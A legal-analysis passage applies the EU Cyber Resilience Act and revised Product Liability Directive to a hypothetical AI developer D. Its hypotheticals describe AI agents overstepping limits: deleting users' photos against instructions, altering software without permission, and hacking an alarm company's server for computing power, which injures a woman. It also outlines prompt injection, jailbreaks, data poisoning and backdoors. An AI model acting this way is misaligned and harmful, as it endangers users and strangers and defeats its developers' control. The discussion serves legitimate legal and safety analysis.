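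The other precedents also count against reading own use into laws that don't mention it. Under the Blue Guide, own use falls outside a product law unless that law includes it. Parliament and the Council adopted the Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive on the same day, 23 October 2024. They included "own use" in the directive's definition of a manufacturer but based the Act's scope on making available, and they are unlikely to have forgotten the concept in one text while using it in the other. Article 5(4) of the Medical Devices Regulation would also be unnecessary if a hospital's use of a device it made itself already counted as marketing.

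Another reason for caution is that when lawmakers apply product rules to own use, they often adjust the duties to suit it, as with hospital devices and laboratory machinery. The Cyber Resilience Act has no such adjustments, so a court that extended it to internal software would have to impose duties written for outside customers. These include a support period of normally at least five years, even though D might replace the system within months.

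*Veedfald* (2001) better supports a broad reading. A Danish hospital flushed a donor kidney with a defective fluid made at another hospital run by the same county authority, and the kidney became unusable. The 1985 directive did not mention own use, and the authority argued that it had never put the fluid into circulation because the fluid had not left its control. The Court of Justice held that using the fluid to prepare an organ for a patient counted as putting the fluid into circulation.

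The judgment shows that a court can fill a gap in the legislation when someone would otherwise go without compensation. But the patient in *Veedfald* was an outsider who had come to the hospital for treatment, while D's system serves nobody outside the company. The Court was also interpreting a defence to a claim for damages, and it reads such defences narrowly to protect victims. A company facing fines for breaching the AI Act or the Cyber Resilience Act has a stronger argument that the rules must be clearly worded.

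The precedents support Pistillo on AI systems, because the AI Act itself says "own use" for systems. They make it harder to extend the Act's rules on models in the same way. The Commission's statement that a model "used for internal processes" can count as placed on the market has the same weakness as the PC example, because guidance cannot add a trigger that the law lacks. Someone who wants to cover such models would do better to cite the machinery and hospital rules as templates for an amendment.

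### Developer D in Dublin, California and the UAE

The two product laws probably give different results for Dublin. Under the Product Liability Directive, the engineers' daily work is commercial use in the Union, so D would lose the defence in Article 11(1)(a). It would not help D much to argue that its Irish subsidiary, rather than the American company that developed the system, put it into service. If the two companies count as one, D has used its own product in the Union. If they are separate, the American company has arguably placed the product on the market by supplying it to the subsidiary for use there.

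A company's own use of software is not enough to bring it under the Cyber Resilience Act, so the result depends on D's corporate structure and on where the software runs. If the American parent gave the Dublin subsidiary a copy of the system to run on the subsidiary's computers, a regulator could call this supply between two legal persons. D would reply that its group is a single producer, as in *O'Byrne*, or that the system is still under development. If the Dublin staff only log in to a system running in California, the July guidance suggests that they have not received a product. D could therefore avoid the Act by keeping the files out of Ireland, without changing how its engineers use the system.

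The use in California is outside both laws as long as the system also runs there. Suppose the system ignored its instructions and deleted family photographs from a private computer in Munich. If D had never given Dublin access to the system, D could rely on Article 11(1)(a), even though the damage occurred in the Union and the system was trained in France. This defence would be less secure if the California staff ran the system on the French cluster, because a court might decide that the use took place where the computers were.

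It would also be less secure if the same version had been used in Dublin. For physical goods, the European Commission looks at each item separately, so a defective toaster sold in Texas does not become an EU product just because an identical one is on sale in Cork. Software is harder to divide into items. Orrick reports that under the July guidance, later downloads of the same version do not count as new placements on the market. The guidance concerns only the Cyber Resilience Act, but an injured person could use the same reasoning to argue that D had put the version as a whole into service in Dublin.

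The transfer to the partner in the UAE looks most like an ordinary supply, since a separate company receives a finished copy under an agreement. But supply counts only if the product is intended for end use on the Union market, and the Commission expressly excludes products made in a member state for export to a third country. So neither law would apply to the transfer, even if the partner paid for the weights. That would change if the product came back to the Union market, for example if the partner sold customers in Spain an application built on D's model. The Deforestation Regulation covers exports as well as sales within the Union, but the Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive have no comparable rule.

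## The Cyber Resilience Act and AI models as software products

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) probably does not apply while D keeps its model in-house. If D sells the model or something built with it, D must protect the product against attack and keep it secure for years. How much of D's work the Act covers depends partly on how customers receive the model and whether securing a product includes securing the systems behind it.

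### Weights, applications and web access

The Act applies to "products with digital elements", which Article 3(1) defines as software or hardware products together with any remote data processing they rely on. The Act also requires a data connection, but this can be indirect, so almost any program on a modern computer meets this condition.

It is less clear whether a file of weights is software. Under Article 3(4), software is the part of an electronic information system "which consists of computer code". The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (March 2026) generally defines computer code as machine code, which a processor executes directly, or source code, which consists of instructions in a programming language. Weights are neither, because they are numbers that a separate program uses in calculations.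 Recital 17 also mentions "software and data" as two different things. Read literally, the Act would treat a company that published only weights as supplying data.

That reading is hard to defend for a model that customers can run. Developers usually supply weights with the code needed to load them, and that code is software. In the same draft, the Commission treats a printer's drivers as part of the printer, even if the user downloads them separately, because the printer cannot work without them. By the same reasoning, weights are part of the program that runs them. A chat application that stores its model on the user's laptop is therefore almost certainly a product, weights included. It is less clear whether a file of weights alone is a product when a company supplies it for others to build on.

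Whether the Act covers a model that a desktop application calls on a server depends on who developed the model. Remote data processing counts as part of a product if the manufacturer developed the software for it, or had it developed under its responsibility, and the product could not perform one of its functions without that processing. If D sold a coding assistant that sent every request to D's own model, the model service would be part of the product. If another company's application called D's model, that company would be responsible for its application and would have to consider the risks of relying on D. D would probably have no duties under the Act, because Recital 12 excludes cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility.

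A model that customers can use only through a website is usually outside the Act. Recital 12 excludes websites that do not support the functionality of a product and leaves software offered as an online service to NIS2. The same model can therefore be covered when customers reach it through D's desktop application but not through a browser. NIS2 may also apply to the model service when customers use the desktop application. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* lists this overlap among the industry concerns that the Commission has not resolved.

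### Test versions and open-source releases

AI companies often release new models as "previews". Article 4(3) lets a company supply unfinished software that does not comply with the Act, but only for the limited period that testing requires and with a visible notice saying so. Under Recital 37, the company should still assess the risks first and meet the security requirements as far as possible. A two-week trial of D's assistant with fifty Irish customers could qualify. A paid preview that stayed open to everyone for a year probably would not, since most customers would be using it for ordinary work.

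The Cyber Resilience Act covers free and open-source software only if someone supplies it commercially. A company that makes no money from such software is not supplying it commercially, but Recital 15 treats an intention to earn money indirectly as commercial, for example by selling other services through a free platform. D could therefore have a manufacturer's full duties if it gave a model away to attract customers to its paid services. The definition of open source requires openly shared source code and a licence that lets everyone use, modify and redistribute it. A model whose licence prohibits certain uses would not meet this definition, even if anyone could download the weights.

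The Act has lighter rules for "open-source software stewards". These are organisations, other than the manufacturer, that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Many are foundations, but Recital 19 also includes businesses that develop and publish such software. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with authorities. It must also report exploited vulnerabilities in software it helps to develop, and severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for that development. Authorities cannot fine stewards for breaching the Act. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Commission has not made clear that occasional support does not make an organisation a steward.

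These rules suit ordinary open-source code, which many people can inspect and repair. They suit frontier models less well, because a developer that publishes weights cannot take them back or force anyone to install a safer version.

### The manufacturer's duties

A manufacturer must assess the product's cybersecurity risks and take the results into account from planning to maintenance (Article 13). The product must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. It must also control access, protect data against disclosure and tampering, and limit the points where attackers could get in. For most products, manufacturers can check their own compliance. Annex III lists products that need stricter assessment, such as operating systems, firewalls and smart home assistants, but it has no entry for AI models as such.

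After the sale, the manufacturer has to fix vulnerabilities without delay, test the product regularly and give outsiders a way to report flaws. Security updates are normally free. The support period is usually at least five years, but under Article 13(10), a company that has marketed a substantially modified version need only fix vulnerabilities in the latest one, provided users can switch to it without extra cost.

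The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must report any vulnerability in its product that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the product's security. It sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix for a vulnerability is available, or a month after the 72-hour notification for an incident. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

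A company may disagree with an authority about when it became "aware". According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Independent guide to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2026), the Commission considers a company aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. The guide adds that ENISA's reporting platform does not yet record that moment, so companies need to keep their own evidence.

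Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt from them unless the manufacturer later makes a substantial modification, but the reporting duties cover older products too. An update can be substantial if it changes what the product is for or increases the cybersecurity risk. Giving an existing assistant a new model that can run commands on the user's computer would probably qualify.

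National authorities can demand internal documents about a product's design and development, and can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the product. Fines for breaching the main duties go up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Overlap with the AI Act

Some products are also high-risk AI systems under the AI Act. Such a product counts as complying with the cybersecurity rules in Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and its declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 demands. Recital 51 of the Cyber Resilience Act requires the risk assessment for these systems to cover data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data, and adversarial attacks, which use inputs designed to make a model fail.

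The Cyber Resilience Act has no similar provision for general-purpose models with systemic risk. A company that builds one into a product must meet the security duty in Article 55 of the AI Act separately. In the March draft, the European Commission wrote only that it might later issue guidance on how the two laws fit together. It also mentioned a planned European Product Act, which would update the general framework that the Cyber Resilience Act is based on.

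### Whether a dangerous capability is a vulnerability

The European Union defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. Some attacks on AI models exploit weaknesses that easily fit this definition. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an assistant that reads the page follows them and sends the attacker the user's files.

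The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities is hard to apply to prompt injection. Developers can usually fix an ordinary bug by changing code, but they may only be able to make prompt injection less likely. The Act probably allows some remaining weakness, because the requirement depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment, and a vulnerability is "exploitable" only if an attacker could use it effectively under practical conditions. Otherwise, it might be illegal to sell an assistant that reads web pages. D could reduce the risk by having the assistant ask for the user's approval before it sends files.

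Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests it was trained to refuse, are less clearly vulnerabilities. Someone who jailbreaks a model to write malware has not harmed the model's other users or stolen their data. Companies must report a flaw only if a malicious actor has exploited it "in a system without permission of the system owner". A user who jailbreaks a model on their own laptop has the owner's permission, but a user who does it on D's servers presumably doesn't, because D owns them. Whether D must report a jailbreak could therefore depend on where the model runs, which has little to do with the harm. Recital 68 also describes exploitation as a security breach, and it is not obvious that a harmful answer is one.

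Capability alone fits the definition even less well. A model may be able to find and exploit flaws in other companies' software without having any flaw of its own. The same is true of the tools that security professionals use to break into systems with the owners' consent. The Act requires such a tool to be secure but doesn't require it to be harmless to others.

Two provisions do concern harm to others. Annex I requires products to minimise their negative impact on the availability of services from other devices or networks, so an AI agent that overloaded other companies' servers might breach it. Article 57 lets authorities act against a product that complies with the Act but presents both a "significant cybersecurity risk" and another risk, such as one to people's safety. The definition of "significant cybersecurity risk" does not expressly require the incident to affect the product itself,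 so an authority could plausibly argue that it covers a widely sold agent with strong hacking abilities. That argument would apply only to products on the market and risks connected to cybersecurity, so help with making a biological weapon would fall under other laws.

According to heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act*, the Commission believes that powerful AI models with cyber capabilities are making the Act more important. This makes most sense as a point about defence. If AI makes it easier to find flaws in routers and operating systems, their manufacturers need to leave fewer flaws and fix the remaining ones faster. The Act can help with that without restricting the AI models.

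### Developer D before and after a release

D has no duties under the Act before it releases anything, unless a transfer to its Irish subsidiary counts as supply. It may report incidents to ENISA voluntarily.

Suppose D then sells a spreadsheet program in Ireland. The program contains no AI, but D's internal system wrote most of its code. This is the strongest case for the Act indirectly reaching the internal system, because D must consider cybersecurity risks while it develops the program. One risk is that the system could insert a backdoor, by mistake or because an attacker had tampered with it. D would have good reason to review the code the system writes and limit the system's access to the release process. An authority checking the program could ask for internal documents about how D developed it.

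The reporting rules can also cover events inside D. Under Recital 68, severe incidents include those that affect a manufacturer's development processes in a way that could increase the risk to users or other people. Unlike an exploited vulnerability, a severe incident need not involve a malicious actor, since the early warning must state whether the company suspects one. If D's internal agent changed the spreadsheet program without permission and exposed users' data, D would have to send an early warning within 24 hours.

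The internal system would still not be a product. Under Recital 11, the rules on remote data processing do not require a manufacturer to manage the security of its whole network. Sorena's *Remote data processing solutions*, a compliance vendor's summary of the March draft, describes the Commission's example of a banking application. The interface that the application connects to can be part of the product. The bank's separate account systems are not part of it, but the bank must still assess and reduce the risks they create for the application. D's internal system is in a similar position.

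The Act therefore requires D to protect the spreadsheet program from D's internal system, but not to make that system safe in general. If a thief copied the weights without affecting the program, or an internal agent attacked another company, D would normally not have to report the incident under the Act. At most, an authority could order D to withdraw or recall the program, and D could still train and use the model.

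The Act would reach further if D sold a desktop assistant that ran on the internal model. The model service would then be part of the product, and developing the product would include training the model. D would have to assess whether someone could have poisoned the text it scraped from the web, and protect the weights against tampering. The Act would thus cover the security of the French training run, but only because D had decided to market the result. It would still not cover a more capable model that D kept for its own staff. D could also avoid most of these duties by offering the assistant only through a website.

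If D released the desktop assistant in early 2027, the reporting duties would apply immediately. Most of the other duties would apply only if D substantially modified the assistant on or after 11 December 2027, which is likely if D keeps adding new abilities.

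## Claims against AI developers under the revised Product Liability Directive

The revised Product Liability Directive, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers compensation for people hurt by defective products. The Cyber Resilience Act lets authorities act against insecure products but does not provide compensation. Under the directive, a person injured by an exploding kettle must prove that the kettle was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive extends this no-fault liability to software, including AI.

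The new rules cover products that companies first market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December, as many summaries still do. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) moved the date by a day, apparently because a product first sold on 9 December would otherwise have fallen under neither the new directive nor the 1985 one. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* suggests that any later update might bring older products under the new rules, but Recital 40 treats a product as newly marketed only after a substantial modification.

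### Software, weights and advice

The 1985 directive left unclear whether software was a product. The revised directive covers software however customers receive it, including a model that people use only through a website.

Under recital 13, information is not a product, so the Directive does not cover the content of digital files such as e-books or "the mere source code of software". A file of weights that nobody runs might also count as information, but this matters little in practice because a model can hardly injure anyone until someone runs it. Any intangible item that a manufacturer builds into a product can also be a component.

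Harmful advice is a harder case, because a chatbot is software but its answers are information. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* gives a language model's bad career tip as an example of something product liability does not cover, but that is an easy case because a career tip injures nobody. If a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of medicine, its developer could argue that the harm came from information the user chose to follow. The user could reply that the program, unlike an e-book, produced the advice itself, and that this flaw makes the program unsafe. The user's argument seems better, but the directive does not settle the question.

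### Whom the injured person can sue

The main defendant is the manufacturer, which can be the company that developed the product or one that sells it under its own name. A business that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026). The maker of a defective component is also liable if the product's manufacturer integrated the component or agreed to its integration. Developer D would be the component maker if another company built D's model into a device.

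The injured person can claim the full amount from any of the liable companies. The companies can agree among themselves who ultimately pays, but no contract can limit what they owe the injured person.

D is an American company, so a claimant could also sue the importer of its product or D's authorised representative, a company in the Union with a written mandate to act for D. The Irish subsidiary could be either. If D had neither, a firm that stores and ships the product could be liable. A distributor is liable only if the claimant cannot identify any of these parties in the Union and the distributor does not name one of them, or its own supplier, within a month.

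A company that substantially modifies someone else's product and puts it back on the market becomes its manufacturer. According to Computer Weekly, training an AI system on one's own data could be such a modification. D might therefore try to blame a customer that had fine-tuned D's model. This would be difficult if D had offered the fine-tuning as a service, because a modification D authorises counts as within D's control.

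### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public at large is entitled to expect. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's foreseeable use, its cybersecurity, and its ability to learn after release. A notice that the model can make mistakes would not protect D, because under Recital 31 warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

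Not every error an AI model makes is a defect under the directive. Releasing a safer model does not by itself prove that the previous one was defective, and the directive does not specify how reliable a general-purpose model has to be. Courts will probably expect more reliability from a model that controls a car than from one that suggests recipes.

A ruling that one copy of a model is defective could help claimants harmed by other copies. Under Recital 30, a court may treat a product as defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The recital mentions life-sustaining medical devices, but the reasoning applies even more strongly to software, since every copy of a model version normally has the same weights.

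### Which losses count

Only natural persons can claim, although an insurer that has paid an injured person can take over the claim, and national law may allow an organisation to sue on behalf of several people. Article 6 covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health. Mondaq's *Navigating The Evolving Product Liability Landscape* describes the inclusion of psychological damage as notable for Ireland, where courts have traditionally limited claims for psychological harm alone.

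People can claim for damaged property unless the owner uses it exclusively for work. The rule for data is stricter, because any professional use rules out a claim. A photographer could claim for a camera that she uses both at work and on holiday, but not for files that she uses for both. The loss of data must also cause a financial loss, so she could not claim for private pictures that she could restore from a free backup. The European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* reports that Parliament had wanted to exclude data losses worth less than €1,000, but the final text has no such threshold. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) points out that the old €500 threshold for property damage has also been removed.

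The directive does not cover purely financial losses, privacy violations or discrimination. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and the directive would not change that. Hugging Face could not use the directive to claim for last summer's attack by OpenAI's agents either, because companies cannot claim under it.

### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. With an AI model, the developer holds most of the evidence. Under Article 9, a court must therefore order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. A claimant might request test results, records of similar failures and logs of what the system did. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by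 limiting who may attend a hearing.

Countries are implementing this rule differently. According to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile existing information into new documents. Finland's draft limits orders to how a company presents existing evidence and rules out fines for disobeying them. Finland's limit is hard to reconcile with Recital 42, which expressly includes newly compiled documents. A claimant facing D's millions of log entries may need a summary more than the entries themselves.

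In Germany, the dispute was over when companies should disclose evidence and how to protect trade secrets. At a hearing described in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), Julian Kulaga of the chamber of commerce DIHK said safeguards for trade secrets were missing. Felix Methmann of the consumer federation vzbv wanted victims to have a right to evidence before they sue. Gerhard Wagner of Humboldt University saw little need for that because he expected companies to disclose evidence early anyway, if only to discourage hopeless claims.

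Article 10 also lets courts presume some facts, although the defendant may rebut each presumption.

| What has happened or what the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant did not disclose the evidence it had to disclose | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that protects against this kind of damage | Defect |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | Defect |
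| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The last row matters most when nobody can establish why a model behaved as it did. Suppose an assistant deletes a user's family photographs, and the logs show the command but not why the model gave it. The user does not have to explain how the model works, or even how its complexity makes proof difficult. She must still show that the assistant was likely to have been defective. She could do this by citing reports of similar deletions by the same version, or by ruling out other explanations such as her own mistake. "Likely" is a lower standard than many national courts normally require, but the directive does not set a percentage for it.

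The presumption covers only the point that is too difficult to prove. A user who can easily show that the assistant deleted her files, but not that it was defective, still has to prove the causal link in the ordinary way. Claimants must also prove, without the help of any presumption, that damage occurred and whose system caused it. The directive therefore helps a customer, who knows which product failed, more than a stranger whose computer was damaged by an unknown agent.

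Missing logs can help the claimant too. Under Recital 46, a product without the logging that the law requires is presumed defective. The AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems would not normally apply to a coding assistant. Even so, without records D would find it hard to rebut a presumption.

Finland and Sweden propose to drop the word "excessive", so that ordinary difficulties might be enough. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) questions whether this is allowed, because member states generally may not make the rules stricter or more lenient. Mondaq's commentary on the revised directive warns that the presumptions might significantly erode the claimant's burden of proof. Easing that burden is largely the purpose of the presumptions in claims about opaque models, and the likelihood requirement still protects defendants against purely speculative claims.

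### Defences after release

A manufacturer is not liable if the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence where the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. A developer keeps control as long as it can supply updates, so it controls a model on its own servers for as long as the model runs there. The directive does not oblige the developer to update anything, but a developer that leaves a dangerous flaw in place cannot defend itself by arguing that the flaw appeared only after the model went on the market.

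Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what D's engineers knew. The relevant time includes the whole period in which the model is under D's control, which weakens the defence for models that D keeps updating. But Article 11(2) does not remove this defence, so D could still use it for a flaw that an update introduced.

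The result may depend on how a court describes the defect. D could argue that nobody could have predicted this prompt would make the model delete these files. The claimant would answer that developers have long known that agents sometimes run destructive commands. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) describes the test as specific to the product and the defect in question, which helps D a little. But D should lose if ordinary testing would have revealed the tendency, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular command.

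Member states may keep existing exceptions to this defence. Finland's draft law omits the defence, Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products, and Hungary limits it for medicines. A country could also abolish it for AI systems if it justified the change by a public interest, such as security or health, and notified the Commission first.

An attacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if the product was defective, for instance because it had a security flaw. A court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault, for example by negligently failing to install an update.

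Like the Cyber Resilience Act, the directive exempts free and open-source software only outside commercial activity. Supplying software for money counts as commercial activity, as does supplying it in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If a university published an open model for free and a toy company built it into a talking doll, the toy company, not the university, would be liable for defects in the model.

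A claimant has three years to sue from when they learned, or could have learned, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product was first marketed or put into service, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten-year period, but an ordinary update does not.

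### National laws in December 2026

Member states had to adopt national laws by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's survey from late summer lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished and twelve more countries as having drafts. France and Ireland had taken only initial steps. An Eversheds Sutherland article dated 3 November counts only Hungary and Croatia. Reed Smith's count is more convincing because it gives the date and number of Lithuania's act.

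Germany's parliament was due to vote on a new product liability law on 8 October (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion announced that week that it had passed (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). The law covers apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). In Austria, the government had consulted on a draft but not yet sent a bill to parliament as of 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

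The delays matter because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so an injured person in a country without a new law could not rely on it directly against D. Courts there would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible. They might accept that software is a product, but they could hardly create a new disclosure procedure. The law of the country where the injured person lives normally applies if the product is on sale there, so a German customer would benefit from Germany's new law even if Ireland had none.

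### A water heater that runs on D's model

Suppose that in 2027 a company in Stuttgart sells a voice-controlled water heater that sends each request to D's model in California. A man in Hamburg asks for a warm bath, the model sets the water to 75°C, and he suffers severe burns.

He can sue the Stuttgart company as manufacturer. The heater's voice control cannot work without D's model, so the model counts as part of the product. He can therefore also sue D if the model was defective and made the heater defective. Scalding water after a request for a warm bath is probably an obvious malfunction. The court would then presume that the heater was defective and, since burns are a typical result, that the defect caused them. He would not need to know why the model set the temperature to 75°C.

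D's best defence is that the heater's design was at fault, because a simple temperature limit would have prevented the accident. If D proves this, the Stuttgart company alone is liable. D could also argue that its general-purpose model was not defective, since nobody expects such a model to be a safety device. Both arguments would be weaker if D had advertised the model for controlling household appliances.

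If the problem began after D updated the model in the week before the accident, D could not avoid liability by showing that the earlier version was safe. In Germany, D could still try to prove that nobody could have discovered the flaw, but a few hundred test requests would probably have revealed it. The man could recover his medical costs, lost income and compensation for pain under German law, but not the price of the heater.

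### An internal agent that injures a stranger

In the second case, D has released nothing. A woman in Munich wears an alarm button that calls for help if she falls. One of D's internal agents, looking for more computing power, breaks into the alarm company's server and shuts down the service. The woman falls that night, and because no help comes until morning, her injury becomes permanent.

If D's staff in Dublin had already used the agent for ordinary work, D probably could not rely on the defence that it never marketed the system or put it into service. If they had started using it in spring 2026, the new directive would apply only if D had substantially modified the agent after 8 December. Monthly retraining might count as a substantial modification. But where product safety rules set no threshold, the change must both increase the risk and go beyond what D foresaw in its original risk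 assessment. D could make a substantial modification harder to prove by writing a broad assessment at the start.

The public has no specific expectations of a system it has never heard of, but it can surely expect a coding agent not to break into other people's computers. The woman's main difficulty would be connecting the attack to D. The alarm company's logs might show only that the attack came from rented servers, and she cannot obtain D's records until she has a plausible claim against D. The SPD group says Germany's new law also requires market surveillance authorities to disclose relevant information. That would help if a German authority had investigated the incident, but probably not if only the AI Office in Brussels had.

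If D had only tested the agent, or had used it only in California, she would have to bring a fault-based claim under national law. Article 2(4) leaves such claims intact. Under section 823 of the German Civil Code, a person or company that negligently injures someone must pay compensation. She would have to prove that D was negligent, for instance by giving the agent internet access without monitoring it or by ignoring an earlier escape. The directive's disclosure rules and presumptions would not help her. The alarm company would also need national law to claim for its own losses, and countries differ on whether they compensate purely financial losses.

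The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made fault-based claims like hers easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026) notes that fault-based liability remains largely a matter for national law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants them to cover testing and development, which would include D's agent. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, but the Act gives the woman in Munich no claim for compensation.

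She may have a better claim against the alarm company. An alarm that fails to call for help does not fulfil its purpose, which is one sign of a defect under Article 7. A security flaw in the connected service could be another. The attack by D's agent would not reduce the alarm company's liability. The company could therefore have to pay without being at fault, and would then have to prove D's negligence to recover the money.

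## Product liability and catastrophic harm

D could afford to compensate the burned man in Hamburg or the injured woman in Munich. But if one of its models caused a disaster across several countries, the claims could exceed the value of everything the company owns. The Product Liability Directive has no separate rules for such disasters.

### How the threat of damages is meant to work

A developer keeps the profits from a risky model, while strangers bear much of the risk. Economists call this a negative externality, a cost that someone imposes on others without paying for it. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that tort law, the law on compensation for harm, directly corrects this. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes will spend on prevention as long as that costs less than the harm it avoids. For example, a €5 million test that prevents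 a 1% chance of a €1 billion accident avoids €10 million of harm on average, so a company liable for the full billion should run it.

Suppose a company has €20 billion in assets and its model has a 1% chance each year of causing €200 billion in harm. The expected loss to society is €2 billion a year. The company can't pay more than it has, so it expects to pay only 1% of €20 billion, or €200 million a year. A precaution that halved the risk would be worth €1 billion a year to society but only €100 million to the company. If the precaution cost €300 million a year, the company would have no financial reason to take it.

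Once the harm exceeds a developer's assets, the developer pays no more if the disaster is worse. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes a developer that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. If the developer has less than $1 trillion and must pay whether or not it was careless, it has no financial reason to choose the safer release.

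The directive can lower D's expected payment further, because companies and public bodies cannot claim under it. If D's agents shut down ports, factories and hospitals, most of the losses might fall on the organisations that run them. If individuals could claim only €10 billion of the €200 billion, D's expected payment under the directive would fall to €0.1 billion a year, a twentieth of the expected harm. If individuals could claim €50 billion, the exclusion would not change D's incentives, because their claims alone would make D insolvent.

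The organisations could still sue under national law if D was at fault and the law covers their kind of loss. D would then have a reason to be careful, since after the disaster it would pay €10 billion if it had been careful but lose all €20 billion if it had not. At a 1% annual risk of disaster, that €10 billion difference is worth at most €0.1 billion a year.

Ramakrishnan prefers fault-based liability partly because it lets a careful company survive. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose one of three safety programmes. Under strict liability, which does not depend on fault, the developer's expected payments would be as follows.

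| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm | Expected payment under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The developer would choose the basic programme, because the better ones would cost it more than they save. Ramakrishnan argues that a fault rule gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the better programmes, since a court might then find that it took reasonable care. On his figures, however, escaping liability altogether is worth at most $50 million to a developer with the basic programme. A fault rule therefore reduces the insolvency problem but does not solve it, because $50 million could justify the extra $40 million for the advanced programme but not the extra $190 million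 for the comprehensive one.

Weil objects that a fault rule would leave some dangers uncovered because, as Ramakrishnan reports his argument, a court cannot blame a company for failing to take a precaution that nobody knows how to take. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model with such dangers can itself be careless. He found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The dispute matters less under the directive, which requires the claimant to prove a defect rather than carelessness.

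### Proof, misuse and delay

Even a solvent developer pays only if victims can connect it to their losses. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses AI to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose model it was. The directive's presumptions do not help a claimant identify the model, so thousands of small thefts involving several models might lead to no successful claim against any developer.

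Ramakrishnan points out that this can reward developers for publishing a model's weights, which is riskier than running the model only on their own servers. A developer that runs the model itself can keep logs of what users asked it to do. If it publishes the weights, criminals can run the model elsewhere, and victims will find it harder to prove which model the criminals used.

Deliberate misuse can also make a defect hard to prove, because the model may have done exactly what the attacker asked. If the model is defective, the attacker's involvement does not excuse the manufacturer. Recital 31 treats misuse as foreseeable if it is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", for example when a machine operator loses concentration. Sabotaging a power grid hardly fits that description. A claimant would do better to argue that the public can expect a powerful model to have safeguards against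 known kinds of misuse. This argument would be quite strong if competing models refused the attacker's request and D's did not.

Claimants would have a harder case if a model were stolen. Under recital 49, a company should not be liable if it proves that someone else caused the product to leave the manufacturing process against the company's will. If spies stole the weights of a model that D had neither released nor put into use, D could probably rely on this even if its security had been poor. Victims would then need a fault-based claim under national law. Weil doubts that AI companies can keep out state hackers even if they face liability, so he supports some regulation and government help with security.

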